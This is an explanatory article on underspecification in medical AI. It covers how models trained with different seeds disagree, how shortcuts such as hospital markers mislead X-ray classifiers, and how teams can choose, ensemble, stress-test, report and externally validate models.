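More recent studies have retrained sequence models, but mostly to check overall accuracy. *Predicting gene expression using millions of yeast promoters reveals cis-regulatory logic* trained ten copies of its network, Camformer, each with a different random seed. The squared correlation between predicted and measured expression averaged 0.914 on 71,103 test sequences, with a spread of 0.003, and the study calls the model robust. The five Basenji2 copies also had similar overall scores, so this result doesn't show that the ten Camformer copies would agree on the effect of changing a single DNA letter.

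*Cross-Model Uncertainty-Aware Minimal Editing of Cis-Regulatory Elements for Cell-Type-Selective Design* edits regulatory DNA to be active in one cell type but not in others, and includes the variance between three seeds in the uncertainty of each prediction. Its 95% intervals contained the measured value for 92.3% to 94.0% of test sequences. These sequences came from the same collection of experiments as the training data, so the intervals could be less reliable for newly edited DNA.

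Training on DNA from many people could give networks the examples of variation that the reference genome lacks. *Deep-learning prediction of gene expression from personal genomes* trained Enformer, another sequence model, this way. Changing the learning rate or batch size hardly affected Enformer's final accuracy on one of the main tests, and a fine-tuned version of a third model, Borzoi, did about as well. These results are again averages, so they don't show whether retrained copies would agree on the direction for each gene.

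Many evaluations still use a single copy of a model. *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction* used the copy of Borzoi labelled replicate 3 to predict how variants affect gene expression in blood across several ancestries. *xDecoder unlocks the potential of genomic foundation models*, which predicts gene expression from personal genomes, used replicate 0. If Borzoi's copies disagree as often as Basenji2's, some of the predicted directions in both studies depend on which copy the researchers picked. Rerunning each analysis with the other study's copy would test this without any new training.

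## What to do when tied models behave differently

Suppose ten models have the same validation score, but a stress test shows that their performance on images from a new scanner differs by more than chance would explain. The team can pick the model that performs best on those images, change the pipeline or its data, combine the models, or refer cases on which the models disagree to a doctor. The choice depends mainly on how many labelled cases the team has from the new setting and whether any of the ten models is good enough to use.

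### Choosing the best model

Picking one of the tied models takes the least work, because the models and the test results already exist. This makes sense when the pipeline is underspecified, because some of the tied models may already do what the clinic needs.

The model with the best stress-test score may only have been lucky. In the earlier example, ten models had stress-test accuracies with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the best of ten such models typically scores about 2.3 points above their average. About 2.2 points of that lead would be real if the test had 3,700 cases, but only about 0.6 points if it had 300. In the smaller test, the rest of the lead would disappear on the next 300 patients.

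The team should therefore divide its stress-test patients into two groups before scoring any models, choose a model using one group, and report its performance on the other. If the chosen model fails on the second group, the team needs new cases to test the runner-up, because reusing the same patients would make them part of the selection.

A choice made this way applies to one model and one kind of change. Seeds that do well by luck on one test set don't keep that advantage on a different one, so a model chosen for one new scanner needs another test before the team uses it on the next. The team also has to choose again whenever it retrains.

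### Constraining the pipeline

A constraint builds the requirement into training, so that every new copy should meet it. If a kidney model should not react to the time of a blood test, the developer can add a penalty to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (f(x) − f(T(x)))²

Here f(x) is the predicted risk for a patient's record, T(x) is the same record with the time changed, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If λ is too large, the model may stop using useful information as well, since a model that predicts the same risk for everybody has no penalty.

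The 2020 team argued that such a constraint need not lower in-domain performance when underspecification is the main problem, because some of the tied models already satisfy it. If the validation score clearly falls after a developer adds the constraint, the unwanted cue probably helps prediction on the training data, and the fault is a structural failure.

Constraints can also fail to remove the information they target. Leaving the recorded time out of the kidney data did not reduce in-domain performance, but the time of day could still be predicted from the model's internal activity with 85% accuracy. The developer should retrain the constrained pipeline with several seeds and repeat the stress test to see whether the results have improved and vary less between seeds.

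The hardest part is knowing which constraint is right. The time of a blood test can carry real medical information, so a model forced to ignore it could miss a patient who is getting worse. The 2020 team thought constraints would have to be specific to each application, and said the best way to express them was an open research question.

### Adding data from the target setting

Adding labelled cases from the new scanner or hospital to the training data can steer training towards models that work there. It can also reduce reliance on a misleading cue that every model has learned.

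Adding a few images from the new camera may change little, however. If they make up 300 of 30,000 training images, a model that is ten points less accurate on them loses only 0.1 points of overall accuracy and would still tie with the others under most rules. The team can give the new images more weight in training, and should report their score separately in any case.

Adding training data can also introduce a new shortcut. A model trained on both makes of scanner in Stammel and colleagues' chest X-rays could learn to recognise the make with more pneumonia cases and predict a higher risk for every image from it. Matching the proportion of pneumonia cases across scanners, or weighting the images to the same effect, removes the correlation between make and disease.

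A case used for training can't also be used for testing. A hospital with only 200 labelled cases may do better to keep them for choosing and checking a model than to add them to a training set of many thousands.

### Averaging the models

Instead of deciding which model is best, a team can combine its models into an ensemble by averaging their predictions. Some of the strongest evidence for this approach in medicine comes from Bosma, Peeters and colleagues (2023), in *Reproducibility of Training Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Analysis*. They repeatedly retrained published cancer-detection systems and tested them on patients from other institutions. The table gives the average AUC, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets.

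| Task | Single models | Ensembles |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer on MRI | 0.873 (0.010) | 0.895 (0.008) |
| Pancreatic cancer on CT | 0.886 (0.022) | 0.903 (0.012) |
| Malignant lung nodules on CT, 2D models | 0.871 (0.024) | 0.913 (0.005), 2D and 3D combined |
| Malignant lung nodules on CT, 3D models | 0.892 (0.012) | |

The ensembles had five models each for the first two tasks and twenty for lung nodules. On average, they performed better than single models and varied less between runs. The models in each ensemble were trained on different subsets of the training patients and with different random choices, so averaging models that differ only in seed might help less.

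Averaging the predictions of tied models does not always beat using the best one. In the appendix to the 2020 paper, the team averaged the predictions of differently sized groups drawn from its fifty ImageNet classifiers and compared each average with the best single classifier. On ordinary photographs, a fairly small group beat the best classifier. On damaged or unusual photographs, it took a larger group, and the more the fifty classifiers varied on a test, the larger the group had to be. On pixelated photographs, even the average of all fifty did worse than the best classifier.

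On familiar data, the tied models are about equally good, so a majority vote tends to cancel out their separate mistakes. But some may depend on a cue that no longer works on shifted data. If seven of ten models depend on a quirk of the old camera and three on signs of the disease, the majority vote will also depend on the quirk.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to averaging, because identifying the best classifier for pixelated photographs requires labelled pixelated photographs. A hospital with no labelled cases from its own scanner can still average the models, but it has no sound basis for choosing the best one. With enough labelled cases, it can discard the models that fail the stress test and average the rest, as the 2020 team also suggested.

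Ensembles take more computation to train and run than single models. Bosma and colleagues needed about 180 hours on a graphics processor to train each of their five-model ensembles. They note that running 5 to 20 models is too slow for some uses, such as real-time tracking. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest distillation, which trains one model to imitate the ensemble.

### Measuring how often tied models disagree

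Models with the same average score can disagree about individual patients, so the team should measure this disagreement separately. Marx and colleagues define two measures, both relative to the model the team would otherwise deploy. Ambiguity is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one of the tied models. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if the team switched to one other tied model.

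In their example with 100 people and four classifiers, ambiguity is 100%, because everybody gets a conflicting prediction from some classifier, and discrepancy is 50%. In the data on reoffending, one rival model changed over 17% of predictions, and the choice of model affected 44% of people. A hospital can use ambiguity to see how many patients have a result that depends on the choice of model, and discrepancy to see how many results could change if it switched to one other model.

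Discrepancy has an upper limit. Two models can disagree about a case only if at least one of them is wrong, so

discrepancy ≤ 2 × (error rate of the deployed model) + ε

where ε is the tolerance for a tie. With an error rate of 5% and a tolerance of one point, a switch can change at most 11% of predictions. If the error rate rises to 20% at a new hospital and the models still tie there, the limit rises to 41%. The actual figure may be far lower, but less accurate models have more room to disagree.

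Lockfisch and colleagues measure agreement case by case. If M models assign a case to one of K classes, and nₖ of them choose class k, the share of model pairs that agree is

A = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (M(M − 1))

Some pairs have to agree even when the models are as divided as possible, because there are usually more models than classes. The measure therefore subtracts this minimum and rescales the result:

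adjusted agreement = (A − A_min) / (1 − A_min)

If five models each call a breast lesion benign or malignant, the most even split is three against two. In that split, 8 of the 20 ordered pairs of models agree, so A_min is 0.4.

| Votes | A | Adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.33 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.4 | 0 |

If one of 50 models gives a different prediction from the rest, the case counts as ambiguous, but its adjusted agreement falls only to 0.92. Adjusted agreement is therefore more informative than ambiguity for large sets of models.

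All of these measures use final decisions, so they can overstate or understate how much two models differ. If the threshold is 50%, models that predict risks of 49% and 51% for a patient disagree despite being close, while models that predict 51% and 90% agree. A team whose users see the risk itself should also report how much the predicted risk for each patient differs between models.

### Fifteen hundred models on five kinds of image

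Lockfisch and colleagues trained 1,500 models to find out how common such disagreements are. They used abdominal CT, images of blood cells, breast ultrasound, retinal scans and X-rays. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 50 copies with different seeds. Four architectures on five datasets made up 1,000 of the models, and they used the other 500 to compare different sizes of one architecture.

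Predictions were unstable, meaning that the copies disagreed, for 1.2% of test cases in one combination and 50% in another. Far fewer predictions than that change when a hospital replaces one copy with another. The table shows how often two randomly chosen copies agreed, as a range across the four architectures.

| Images | Agreement between two copies |
|---|---|
| Blood cells | 99.1% to 99.6% |
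| X-rays | 96.0% to 97.3% |
| Retinal scans | 94.0% to 95.9% |
| Abdominal CT | 93.3% to 96.4% |
| Breast ultrasound | 89.4% to 92.9% |

So even for breast ultrasound, retraining once would change the diagnosis in about one case in ten. The share of unstable cases is higher because it grows as a team adds copies. In an earlier version of the study, with 1,400 models, five copies of one architecture disagreed on 1.3% of blood cell images, and the full set of 50 disagreed on 3.1%.

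Those copies were each about 99.1% accurate, and they mostly made the same mistakes. If their mistakes had been independent, at least one of the 50 would have been wrong on about 36% of the images, and the disagreement rate would have been far higher than 3.1%.

The team compared three sizes of EfficientNet, with 5.3, 9.2 and 19.5 million weights. The larger versions generally disagreed as often as the smallest or less often, even though they have more ways to fit the same data. The differences in agreement mostly matched differences in accuracy. On retinal scans and breast ultrasound, larger versions were more accurate and agreed more. On blood cells, size affected neither accuracy nor agreement. On abdominal CT, the middle version was the least accurate and agreed slightly less than the other two. All three sizes are large relative to their training sets, so the result doesn't cover a move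 from a simple model to a deep network.

### Withholding a prediction

Disagreement can also be a warning. Lockfisch and colleagues combined several copies into an ensemble that gives a diagnosis only if all the copies agree and otherwise passes the case to a doctor. The ensemble's coverage is the share of cases it diagnoses itself.

On blood cell images, single copies of the ConvNeXt architecture were 99.0% to 99.4% accurate. When two randomly chosen copies had to agree, they were 99.4% accurate on average and left out only 0.4% of the images.

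Breast ultrasound is a harder case. The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies ranged from 74.4% to 92.2%, so many of them weren't tied in any useful sense. Per 100 patients, the average results work out as follows:

| | Automatic answers | Wrong answers among them | Sent to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the 50 copies | 100 | 8 | 0 |
| Two random copies that agree | 89 | 11 | 11 |
| Six random copies that agree | 75 | 6 | 25 |

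Six random copies left a quarter of the cases unanswered and were 92.4% accurate on the rest, about the same as the best copy's 92.2% on all cases. The team did not need to know which copy was best. But the comparison favors the six copies, because the best copy also had to answer the hardest cases. A fairer comparison would be with a single model that also leaves out the quarter of cases it is least confident about.

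The six wrong answers show the main weakness of the method. All six copies agreed on each of them, so no doctor would get a warning. No rule based on disagreement can detect errors that every copy makes, however many copies are used. When the team began with the ultrasound copies that had the lowest validation scores, it found fewer disagreements than when it began with random ones, because the weak copies were wrong about the same images. In the DNA experiment with Basenji2, all five copies were wrong about 16% of the variants.

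Abstention also shifts some of the arbitrariness from the answers to the choice of which cases to answer. In the earlier version of the study, two ensembles of five models never contradicted each other on the cases that both answered, for either blood cells or breast ultrasound. In the current version, an ensemble of ten ResNet-50 copies gave the same answer as another such ensemble on 87.9% of the ultrasound images that the other had answered. If ensembles that size don't contradict each other either, most of the remaining 12% are cases that one ensemble would diagnose and the other would send to a doctor. That is much safer than conflicting diagnoses, but whether a patient is sent to a doctor can still depend on the seed.

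A team can raise coverage by requiring only 80% or 90% of the copies to agree. Stricter rules were generally more accurate, so the right level depends on how many cases the doctors have time to review and how harmful a mistake would be.

The test images come from the same collections as the training images, so the study provides little evidence about performance on a new scanner or at a new hospital. The closest it comes to testing such a change is with the retinal scans, where the test set has equal numbers of each diagnosis and the validation set doesn't. Accuracy varied between copies by 0.2 to 0.3 points on the 10,832 validation images and by 3 to 6 points on the 1,000 test images. Lockfisch and colleagues compare this to a stress test. They found that the spread on the test images was about what independent errors would produce, so it isn't evidence that some copies are better than others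 at diagnosing a balanced set of patients.

Abstention could work better or worse on shifted data than these figures suggest. If the copies respond differently to a new scanner, they will disagree more and more cases will go to a doctor, as they should. But the copies will agree on wrong answers if they all depend on the same misleading cue, such as surgical ink. A hospital should measure coverage and unanimous errors on its own patients before relying on agreement.

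### When a new method seems to beat an old one

The effect of the seed also matters when judging claims that one method outperforms another. A typical study trains each method once and compares the two models on the same patients. A significant result shows that one trained model is better, which is what a hospital choosing between two finished products needs to know. It doesn't show that the method is better, because retraining with different seeds might reverse the order.

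To measure how often tests falsely find one method superior, Bosma and colleagues compared runs of the same method, where any claim of superiority is false by definition. They retrained the prostate and pancreas ensembles seven times each and the lung ensemble ten times. The usual test, paired bootstrapping, resamples the test patients and counts how often one model beats the other. It gave a p-value below 0.05 in 26 of 174 comparisons (15%), three times the expected 5%.

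The 174 comparisons include each pair of runs twice, once in each direction, so one run was "significantly better" than the other in 26 of 87 pairs, or 30%, when 10% would be expected.

*Random effects during training* (2024) found a similar problem in segmentation after training nnU-Net with 50 seeds on each of three tasks (outlining brain tumours, the hippocampus and the heart). On a held-out test set, the best seed significantly outperformed 0% to 76% of the others, depending on the task and the statistical test. With five-fold cross-validation, the range was 10% to 38%. These are worst cases because they compare every run with the luckiest of 50, but a researcher who tries several seeds for a new method and only one for the old method makes much the same comparison.

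Sanchez and colleagues calculated how large a gap between two methods has to be once the seed is taken into account. For segmentation, they add the between-seed variance of each method, δ², to the usual squared standard error:

SE² = (s_A² + s_B² − 2r × s_A × s_B)/n + δ_A² + δ_B²

Here s is the standard deviation of the Dice score across patients, r is the correlation between the two methods' scores, and n is the number of test patients. Collecting more patients shrinks the first term but leaves δ unchanged. They treat a claim as doubtful if the chance that the true order is the reverse exceeds 5%. With their typical values (s = 0.197, r = 0.67 and δ = 0.01), the formula requires these gaps in Dice, in points out of 100:

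| Test patients | Ignoring the seed | With a between-seed standard deviation of 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 5.0 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 2.3 |

The last figure is 1.645 × √(1² + 1²), where 1.645 is the cut-off for a one-sided 5% test. If the observed gap is only one point, the chance that the other method is really better is about 24%, even with unlimited test data. For classification, the gap must be larger when the test set is small. In the simulations, a six-point difference in accuracy was still doubtful with fewer than 300 test cases.

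The 2.3-point figure may be somewhat too strict. The estimate of δ comes from studies with at most a few hundred test cases. Jordan showed that the spread between seeds on a small test set is partly sampling noise, so the formula may count some of that noise twice. Sanchez and colleagues also expect less variation on larger test sets.

Bosma and colleagues' results suggest that noise explains only part of the gaps between runs. If those gaps are roughly normally distributed, finding 30% of pairs significant instead of 10% means real differences made up about 60% of the variance. Reducing δ accordingly would lower the requirement from 2.3 to about 1.8 points. This is a rough estimate, since the 87 pairs share 24 runs and are far from independent.

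Many published gaps are smaller than either figure. In *Confidence intervals uncovered*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues examined all 221 segmentation papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a large conference on medical image computing. Among the 77 papers with enough detail to analyse, the median gap between the best and second-best method was one point of Dice.

The direct remedy is to train each method several times. With five runs per method, a known between-seed standard deviation of one point and unlimited test data, a gap of only about 1.0 point between the two averages is enough to tell the methods apart. For this comparison, Bosma and colleagues recommend a permutation test that shuffles the runs' scores between the two methods. In simulations where the methods were equally good, the test gave a p-value below 0.05 in 4.7% of cases, close to the expected 5%.

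Three runs per method are barely enough for this test. There are only 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three, so the lowest possible one-sided p-value is 0.05. With five runs per method there are 252 ways, and the lowest possible p-value is 0.004.

Competitions that rank submissions on one training run have the same problem. Bosma and colleagues estimated that if every team in a prostate cancer challenge retrained its system, the leading team would have only a 38% chance of finishing first again. The estimate assumes that all the systems vary between training runs as much as the researchers' own.

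### What to report

Papers differ in how thoroughly they check for variation between training runs. The best validation loss varied by only 0.44% between the six runs of *Eddeep*, which is good evidence of stability on that measure. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a comparison of leukaemia detectors, trained its deep networks with three seeds but ran its significance tests on only one of them. *Specificity- and Calibration-Aware Breast Ultrasound Segmentation via Entropy-Guided Boundary Supervision* (2026) used a single seed, listed this as a limitation, and called for at least five.

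Many papers leave out even the simpler kind of uncertainty. Christodoulou and colleagues found that 54.8% of the 221 segmentation papers reported no variability, and only one gave a confidence interval. They point out that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) stresses confidence intervals in its recommendations, and that TRIPOD+AI, a reporting guideline for clinical prediction models, also covers them. The MICCAI checklist includes a measure of variation, such as error bars.

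Neither a confidence interval nor an error bar necessarily reflects retraining. A developer can calculate both from one model by resampling the test patients. External validation has the same gap, since it can show that one copy works at another hospital without showing that the next copy will. Whichever guideline a team follows, including CLAIM, the checklist for AI in medical imaging, it should say whether its intervals cover the choice of patients, the training run or both. A reader who wants to judge the effect of the seed needs the following:

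- the number of training runs, what differed between them, and how many failed or were left out
- the rule for counting models as tied, and whether the team set it before seeing the stress-test results
- the score of every run on in-domain data and on each stress test, by site and patient group, with the number of patients
- the between-seed standard deviation next to the spread that chance alone would produce
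- calibration and the number of alerts at the decision threshold for each run
- how often two runs disagree about the same patient, and the share of patients on whom any of the runs disagree
- how the team chose the final model, and its results on patients who played no part in that choice
- for a system that can abstain, its coverage, its accuracy on the cases it answers and its unanimous errors, by site and patient group
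- for a claim that one method is better, the number of runs per method and a test that takes the variation between runs into account

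## What these checks cannot show

A developer could report everything on that list, with ten seeds that agree on every test, and the model could still fail at a new hospital. The checks compare models from one pipeline on tests that somebody chose, so they can miss a fault that all the models share or that no test covers.

### Shortcuts that every seed learns

The spread between seeds measures only how much the models disagree. If all ten detect pneumonia partly by recognising the hospital, they will have similar scores at every hospital, including those where they all do badly. This is a structural failure, like the reliance on surgical ink, and it can be mistaken for stability because the seeds agree.

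Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) documented such a case in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. They trained networks on chest X-rays from two hospitals, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the NIH images and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai ones. They kept a third set of images, from Indiana, out of training.

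The network trained on both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the two combined, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. The held-out images already gave a warning, because the AUC fell to 0.805 for Mount Sinai and 0.733 for NIH when the team scored each hospital separately. Recognising the hospital helps a model to rank a Mount Sinai patient above an NIH patient, but not to rank two patients from the same hospital. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined set.

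To check whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, the team built five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%, and only the split of cases between the hospitals varied. The AUCs in the table's second column are calculated from the prevalences alone, and the other AUCs are the networks' results.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC from ranking by hospital alone | AUC on held-out images from both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
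|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network with the best held-out score did worst in Indiana. Only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia, so the figures in the last column are rough. Even so, the drop in score from held-out images to Indiana was statistically significant for all four unbalanced sets, and there was almost none for the balanced set.

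Covering the metal tokens that mark left and right would not have hidden which hospital an image came from. A separate network identified the hospital correctly for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai test images. The tokens were a strong clue, but on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

Zech and colleagues varied the training data, not the seed. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) gives more direct evidence that a different model can have the same fault. In their first dataset, every COVID-19 image came from a collection of published figures and web pages, and every other image came from NIH, so any visible difference between the two sources predicted the disease perfectly. The networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays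 from the Valencia region of Spain. Using a simpler network or a logistic regression on fixed image features instead did not reduce the gap.

A contrastive test exposed the left-or-right marker on X-rays as one of the cues. The team swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, then compared the effect with that of swapping random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers raised the predicted odds of COVID-19 about a millionfold in the negative image and cut them by a factor of about 280 in the positive one. Both changes were far larger than those from swapping random patches, but these figures come from a single pair of images.

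Such a test only works if somebody already suspects the marker. To look for cues nobody had thought of, DeGrave and colleagues also trained an image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and the reverse, and examined what it changed. The generator altered the lungs, as it should, but also markers and the edges of the image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checks the dataset instead of the model. It uses networks that each respond to one cue, such as sharpness. If a network can separate positive from negative images, its cue is available as a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a public collection, but found neither in three collections curated by medical professionals.

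These methods are best at detecting cues that differ between sources. A cue that accompanies the disease everywhere is harder to catch, because a model that uses it can pass every external validation. One example is the chest drain used to treat pneumothorax, though a team that knows about this cue can test the model separately on untreated patients. No available test rules out a cue that every hospital shares and nobody suspects.

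### Passing one stress test says little about another

A team that relies on one or two tests can draw the wrong conclusion even if its models have no shortcut in common. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* describes an experiment in which researchers pre-trained the language model BERT five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each version 20 times to produce 100 models.

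The task was language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. All 100 copies had similar accuracy on ordinary test sentences. The stress tests covered particular weaknesses, such as trouble with spelling mistakes, added negations, and sentences that share words but differ in meaning. For example, "The nurse called the surgeon" does not imply "The surgeon called the nurse", but a model that only counts shared words would predict that it does.

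For most pairs of stress tests, the copies' accuracies were only weakly correlated. At a correlation of 0.2, results on one test account for 4% of the variation in results on another. A copy that did well on the test with spelling mistakes was therefore not much more likely than the others to do well on the test with shared words.

When results on different tests are only weakly correlated, it is harder to find a model that meets many requirements. Suppose a team has ten tests and 80% of its models pass each one. If the results are independent, only 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, of the models would pass all ten. Among ten models with the same validation score, that is about one, and the team could not identify it from any single test.

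The BERT result is uncertain, partly because the 100 copies come from only five pre-training runs and so provide less independent information than 100 separate models would. Sampling noise also lowers the correlations between tests. If half the variation in each set of scores were noise, two tests that truly ranked the models identically would show a correlation of only 0.5. The correlations might also be higher for medical images, where several tests may depend on the same feature of a scanner.

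The best response is to directly test every requirement that matters on the model the clinic will use, but this still misses the requirements nobody wrote down. The 2020 team described good coverage of possible failures as a major challenge, and there is no way to calculate what share of those failures a set of tests covers.

### What fine-tuning seeds leave out

In the BERT experiment, accuracy on the stress tests differed between the five pre-trained versions, even though they had the same design and training data. A team that fine-tuned only one version would not see those differences, however many fine-tuning seeds it tried.

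If σ_p is the standard deviation due to pre-training and σ_f the one due to fine-tuning, and the two effects simply add up, repeating the whole process gives

total standard deviation = √(σ_p² + σ_f²)

Suppose the standard deviation of scores on a stress test is 2 points from pretraining (σ_p) and 1 point from fine-tuning (σ_f). Repeatedly fine-tuning one pretrained model would show a spread of about 1 point, but repeating both pretraining and fine-tuning would show a spread of about 2.2 points.

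A design like the one used for BERT can separate the effects of pre-training and fine-tuning. Averaging the 20 scores from each pre-trained version mostly cancels out the effect of fine-tuning. If σ_f is 1 point, fine-tuning alone would make these averages vary by 1/√20, or about 0.2 points. Any spread well beyond that must come from pre-training. Five pre-trained versions are enough to detect a large effect but give only a rough estimate of its size.

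The 2020 team warned that results from a single pre-trained version of BERT may not hold for BERT in general. The same applies to medical foundation models, large models that developers pre-train once and others adapt to many tasks. If ten hospitals fine-tune the same foundation model and get similar results, their agreement is weak evidence that the approach is sound, because all ten started from the same weights.

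Researchers with access to a model's weights can at least look for known shortcuts. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) does this with linear probes, simple classifiers attached to different layers of the network, to find which layers contain information about cues such as chest drains. A probe can show that this information is present, but further tests are needed to show whether the final diagnosis depends on it.

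Another option is to repeat the experiment on a small scale. The *Nanopath* project keeps training short enough for its maintainers to retrain promising leaderboard entries with new seeds. This makes it practical to study how results vary, but it only partly solves the problem. The standard recipe always starts from the same weights, so runs with different seeds share an earlier training stage. Also, no one has established that the best small recipes remain best at a larger scale.

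A team can also compare its model with one built on a different foundation model. Cases where the two models disagree deserve a closer look, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of the pre-training seed, because the models usually differ in data and design as well. If a large model has been pre-trained only once, measuring that effect requires more pre-training runs.

### Models that a hospital cannot retrain

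A hospital that buys a commercial model normally receives one finished copy and can't change even the fine-tuning seed. It therefore can't find out whether that copy is typical of models trained the same way or happened to turn out better. This matters less while the model stays the same, because the hospital can test the copy it will use. Those test results may not hold after an update, because a retrained model may behave differently even if the vendor reports the same accuracy.

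The most useful test is on the hospital's own labelled patients, with separate results for each scanner and department, because a hospital-wide average can hide a model's reliance on a shortcut. At Mount Sinai, a network could tell portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1%) than in the emergency department (32.8%), so recognising the department would help a model predict pneumonia.

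The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the system stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they looked at the images. A buyer should look at a few dozen images from each machine before running any statistics. For larger collections, the software in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* flags images for a person to check.

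Contrastive tests also work on a finished product, because they need only its inputs and outputs. A hospital could make two copies of each of 200 X-rays, covering the left-or-right marker on one and a random patch of the same size on the other. If covering the marker changes none of the 200 decisions, the true share of affected patients is probably below about 1.5%. Tools such as *RoentMod* (2025), which edits chest X-rays to identify shortcuts, could extend this test to changes in the image of the body itself, if radiologists check the edits. The test is less sensitive when the product shows only a yes or no, because the predicted risk can change a lot without crossing the threshold.

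Before updating a model, a hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored cases. Even if their average accuracy is the same, doctors can review the cases where the two disagree to see whether the new version's mistakes are more dangerous than the old one's.

The hospital can also ask the vendor how many times it trained the model, how the other runs performed and how it chose this one, but the hospital has no independent way to check the answers. The contract could require the vendor to give advance notice of updates and access to the new version for testing.

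### When developers reuse a stress test

A stress test is most informative the first time developers run it. Once they use its results to choose or improve their models, a good score on it partly reflects tuning to that test.

Part of this is luck in picking the best of several tied models, and the effect of that luck grows with the number of models tried. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions on 300 external cases like those in the earlier example, the best will typically appear about 2.4 points better than it is. With 100 versions, it will appear about 3.3 points better.

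The other part comes from learning what the test contains. A developer who sees that a model fails on rotated X-rays can add rotated images to the training data. This improves the model, but after any augmentation that matches the test, a good score is weak evidence of how the model handles other changes.

*Nanopath* shows how heavily researchers can use one public test. By September 2026, the project had received 1,269 training runs from 20 contributors, all scored on the same set of tasks. Lucky random seeds can't explain the progress on its leaderboard, because the best of 1,269 equally good runs would score only about 0.007 above average, far less than the gain from better recipes.

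Retraining with a new seed can reveal that a good score came from a lucky run, but not that the training recipe happens to suit the particular test images, because the retrained model is tested on the same images. The team acknowledges this risk. It also compared its scores with three external benchmarks and found correlations between 0.81 and 0.93 across 20 models. That is encouraging, but the team had redesigned its scoring after looking at those benchmarks. A comparison using new models and new groups of patients would be a stronger check.

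The best protection is a set of cases that developers never see. A hospital or another independent body holds the cases, reports only the final result and limits the number of attempts. Even a hidden test becomes less informative if developers can resubmit after every failure, so the cases have to be replaced from time to time. Replacing them may be impossible for a rare disease. A hospital that sees 20 patients a year with the condition would need five years to collect 100 new cases, and its equipment might change in the meantime.

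### The next hospital and the next year

External validation is the usual answer to most of these problems. A 2026 review, *AI-driven radiogenomics in gynecologic oncology*, calls independent validation at several centres the minimum standard. This is a sensible minimum, but a model that performs well at one site may still perform poorly at the next.

The pneumonia networks trained on a single hospital illustrate this:

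| Training hospital | AUC on its own held-out images | AUC in Indiana | AUC at the other training hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.695 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 | 0.717 |

Neither drop in Indiana was statistically significant, but both drops in the last column were. A developer with only the Indiana data could have announced that both networks generalised, but 39 pneumonia cases were too few to support that claim. The 95% interval for the NIH network in Indiana, 0.644 to 0.807, includes its significantly worse result at Mount Sinai.

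Larger studies also find differences between sites. Zech and colleagues cite a study of retinal photographs by Ting and colleagues in which the AUC ranged from 0.889 to 0.983 across external datasets. *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026) tested a Thai chest X-ray system trained on 874,858 images from one hospital. The developers report an average AUC of 0.994 on data from that hospital and 0.970 across 13 hospitals.

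That is a strong result, and 13 hospitals are far more informative than one. But the average would also be 0.970 if twelve hospitals had an AUC of 0.98 and the thirteenth had 0.85. A hospital considering the system needs to see each hospital's result, especially the worst.

The results from k hospitals also give a rough range for the next. If m is their average AUC and s the standard deviation between hospitals, the 95% range is

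m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where t depends on k and is larger when there are few hospitals. Suppose m is 0.970 and s is 0.02. With 13 hospitals, t is 2.18 and the range extends down to about 0.92. With three hospitals, t is 4.30 and it extends down to 0.87. One hospital gives no estimate of s, so there is no range to calculate. The formula also assumes that the next hospital resembles those already tested, which may be wrong if it has a new type of scanner.

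*Metadata Insufficiency and Reporting Deficits in Medical AI Generalization*, a July 2026 preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, is too unreliable to use as broader evidence. It claims to cover 100 external validations and gives a median drop in AUC of about 0.09 for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and CT. But its search of ten years of literature found exactly 100 records, all of which met the criteria, although a search that broad normally returns many irrelevant studies. The abstract also names three study features that passed the paper's threshold for a reliable signal, while the results section lists four.

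Its main conclusion doesn't follow either. The preprint tried to predict each drop in performance from 13 details of the study, such as the size of the training set, and did worse than predicting the average drop every time. It attributes this to poor reporting, but a flexible prediction method trained on only 100 studies could fail for other reasons. The systematic review that Gao describes, in which 81% of radiology models performed worse on external data, is a better guide to how common such drops are.

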